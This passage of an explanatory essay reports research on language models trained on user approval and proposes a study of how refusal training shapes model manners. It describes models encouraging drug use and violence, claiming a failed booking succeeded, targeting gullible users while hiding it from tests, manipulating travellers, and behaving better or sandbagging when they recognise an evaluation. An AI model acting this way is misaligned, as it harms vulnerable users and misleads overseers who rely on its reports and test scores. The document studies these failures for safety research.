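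The model soon learned to do whatever earned approval. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that. When its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users gullible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

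Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often did not detect the change in behaviour, even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gullible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model. A random sample of 300 therapy users would include about six gullible ones, and a general test might not include any.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful advice by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, in some runs as much as 75 per cent of the total. This did little to stop the advice, but it improved the model's scores on the tests. Anyone who used those tests to compare models with more and less safety training would have concluded that the extra training improved the models' conduct much more than it did.

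Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but it also led the booking assistant to talk users out of travelling instead of lying about its bookings. Graders found this manipulation harder to recognise than open encouragement of drug use.

The users were language models, and the researchers described some of the set-ups as unrealistic. Real people might not reward such advice so consistently. The study also didn't vary the amount of refusal training, so it can't show whether a model with less of it would have learned these habits faster. It does show that a safety-trained model can learn them, and that this may not show up in its average scores.

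### When a model recognises a test

Language models may behave better when they know they are being tested, as people do when they know someone is watching. A 2025 paper by Needham, Edkins and colleagues is titled *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers how models represent it, whether they mention it and how to control it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, but in a test of manners the more likely problem is that they behave better than usual.

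If a model recognises a share *a* of the test conversations, its measured failure rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}} = a\,F_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{unaware}}$$

If two models recognise tests equally often and change their behaviour in the same way when they do, a comparison will still correctly show which one fails more often. But suppose both models fail 2 per cent of the time when they are unaware of being tested and never when they are aware. If the refusal-trained model recognises half the conversations as tests and the less-refusing one recognises a tenth, their measured failure rates will be 1 and 1.8 per cent. A tester would wrongly conclude that cutting refusal training had nearly doubled the failures.

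These figures are invented, and the bias could run the other way. Refusal training could plausibly affect whether a model recognizes a test, because the harmful prompts in the training data resemble the ones in safety tests. The obvious precaution is to make test conversations look like real ones. A question about what the model would do as ruler of the world sounds more like a test than "hey I feel bored" does. OpenAI's trait-trained model gained less on tests built from real usage, perhaps partly because it recognized the artificial ones.

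### A study that could answer the question

A direct test would start from one base model and train several versions that differ only in how they learn to respond to harmful requests. An open model with public pretraining data would be best, since researchers could check how many refusals it had already read. Four versions would be enough to separate the explanations that earlier experiments mixed together:

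| Version | Training data on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| No refusals | None, with extra ordinary examples in their place |
| Curt refusals | A stock sentence |
| Considerate refusals | A reason and a safer alternative |
| Compliance | A full answer |

Comparing the first two versions would show how bare refusals affect a model's ordinary behaviour. The considerate version would show whether a model learns manners from well-written refusals, and the compliance version would show whether training on harmful answers causes the damage OpenAI saw in its helpful-only GPT-4o. All four would get the same ordinary examples, including ones that admit ignorance or gently redirect the user, which a crude filter would remove. The researchers would also have to measure how often each version refuses, in case the training made less difference than intended.

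Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, training on insecure code lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.99 points with one seed, which was not quite significant, and by 2.06 with another. If runs of the same version vary with standard deviation σ<sub>run</sub>, and conversations within a run with σ<sub>conv</sub>, the standard error of the average over *s* runs of *m* conversations each is

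$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{conv}}^2}{s\,m}}$$

Adding conversations reduces the error from sampling conversations, but not the error from variation between runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a study with one run per version can't get its standard error below 2 points, even with a million conversations. With five runs per version, the minimum would be about 0.9 points.

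The conversations should be ordinary and last for several turns, because a model may respond kindly at first and become impatient or flattering when the user argues. They might concern a breakup, a quarrel at work, a worrying lump or a plan to stop taking a medication. Volunteers could discuss their own problems, as long as someone monitored the conversations and could step in. The researchers would include more vulnerable users than a random sample would contain, report those users' results separately, and only then weight the results to match different kinds of product. A questionnaire on social norms would be easy to add and would check that all versions can still identify what people consider appropriate.

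Several people from each of several cultures would rate the conversations without knowing which version they were reading. Asking them separately whether the model was considerate, honest, useful and free of lecturing would be better than asking only whether it was "acceptable", since raters can mean different things by that word. All versions should run with the same chat template and settings, because a faulty template can make a model seem to have a different character.

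Hiding the version from raters is difficult because a refusal strongly suggests which version wrote the reply. Discarding every conversation with a refusal would remove that hint, but also the cases where the versions differ most. It would be better to choose requests that no version has good reason to refuse, and have raters judge any refusal like any other reply. If a user asks how to tell her children about a divorce and gets a stock apology, for example, the score should reflect that she was treated badly.

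Such a study would be large but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent, it would need about 2,300 independent conversations per version, before allowing for variation between runs. With four versions and three raters per conversation, that comes to nearly 28,000 ratings. Model graders could do some of the rating once researchers had checked them against human ratings for each culture and each version.

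The result would still apply only to one base model and one recipe. Larger models might respond differently. Commercial assistants also go through far more reinforcement learning than a study like this has the budget for, so a version that behaved well in the study might behave worse after that further training. The study would not measure faults that occur once in 100,000 conversations, or test agents that send emails and spend money on a user's behalf. And if the raters in Lagos and Leeds disagreed about which version had better manners, the data could show how far apart they were, but a developer would still have to decide whose view to follow.
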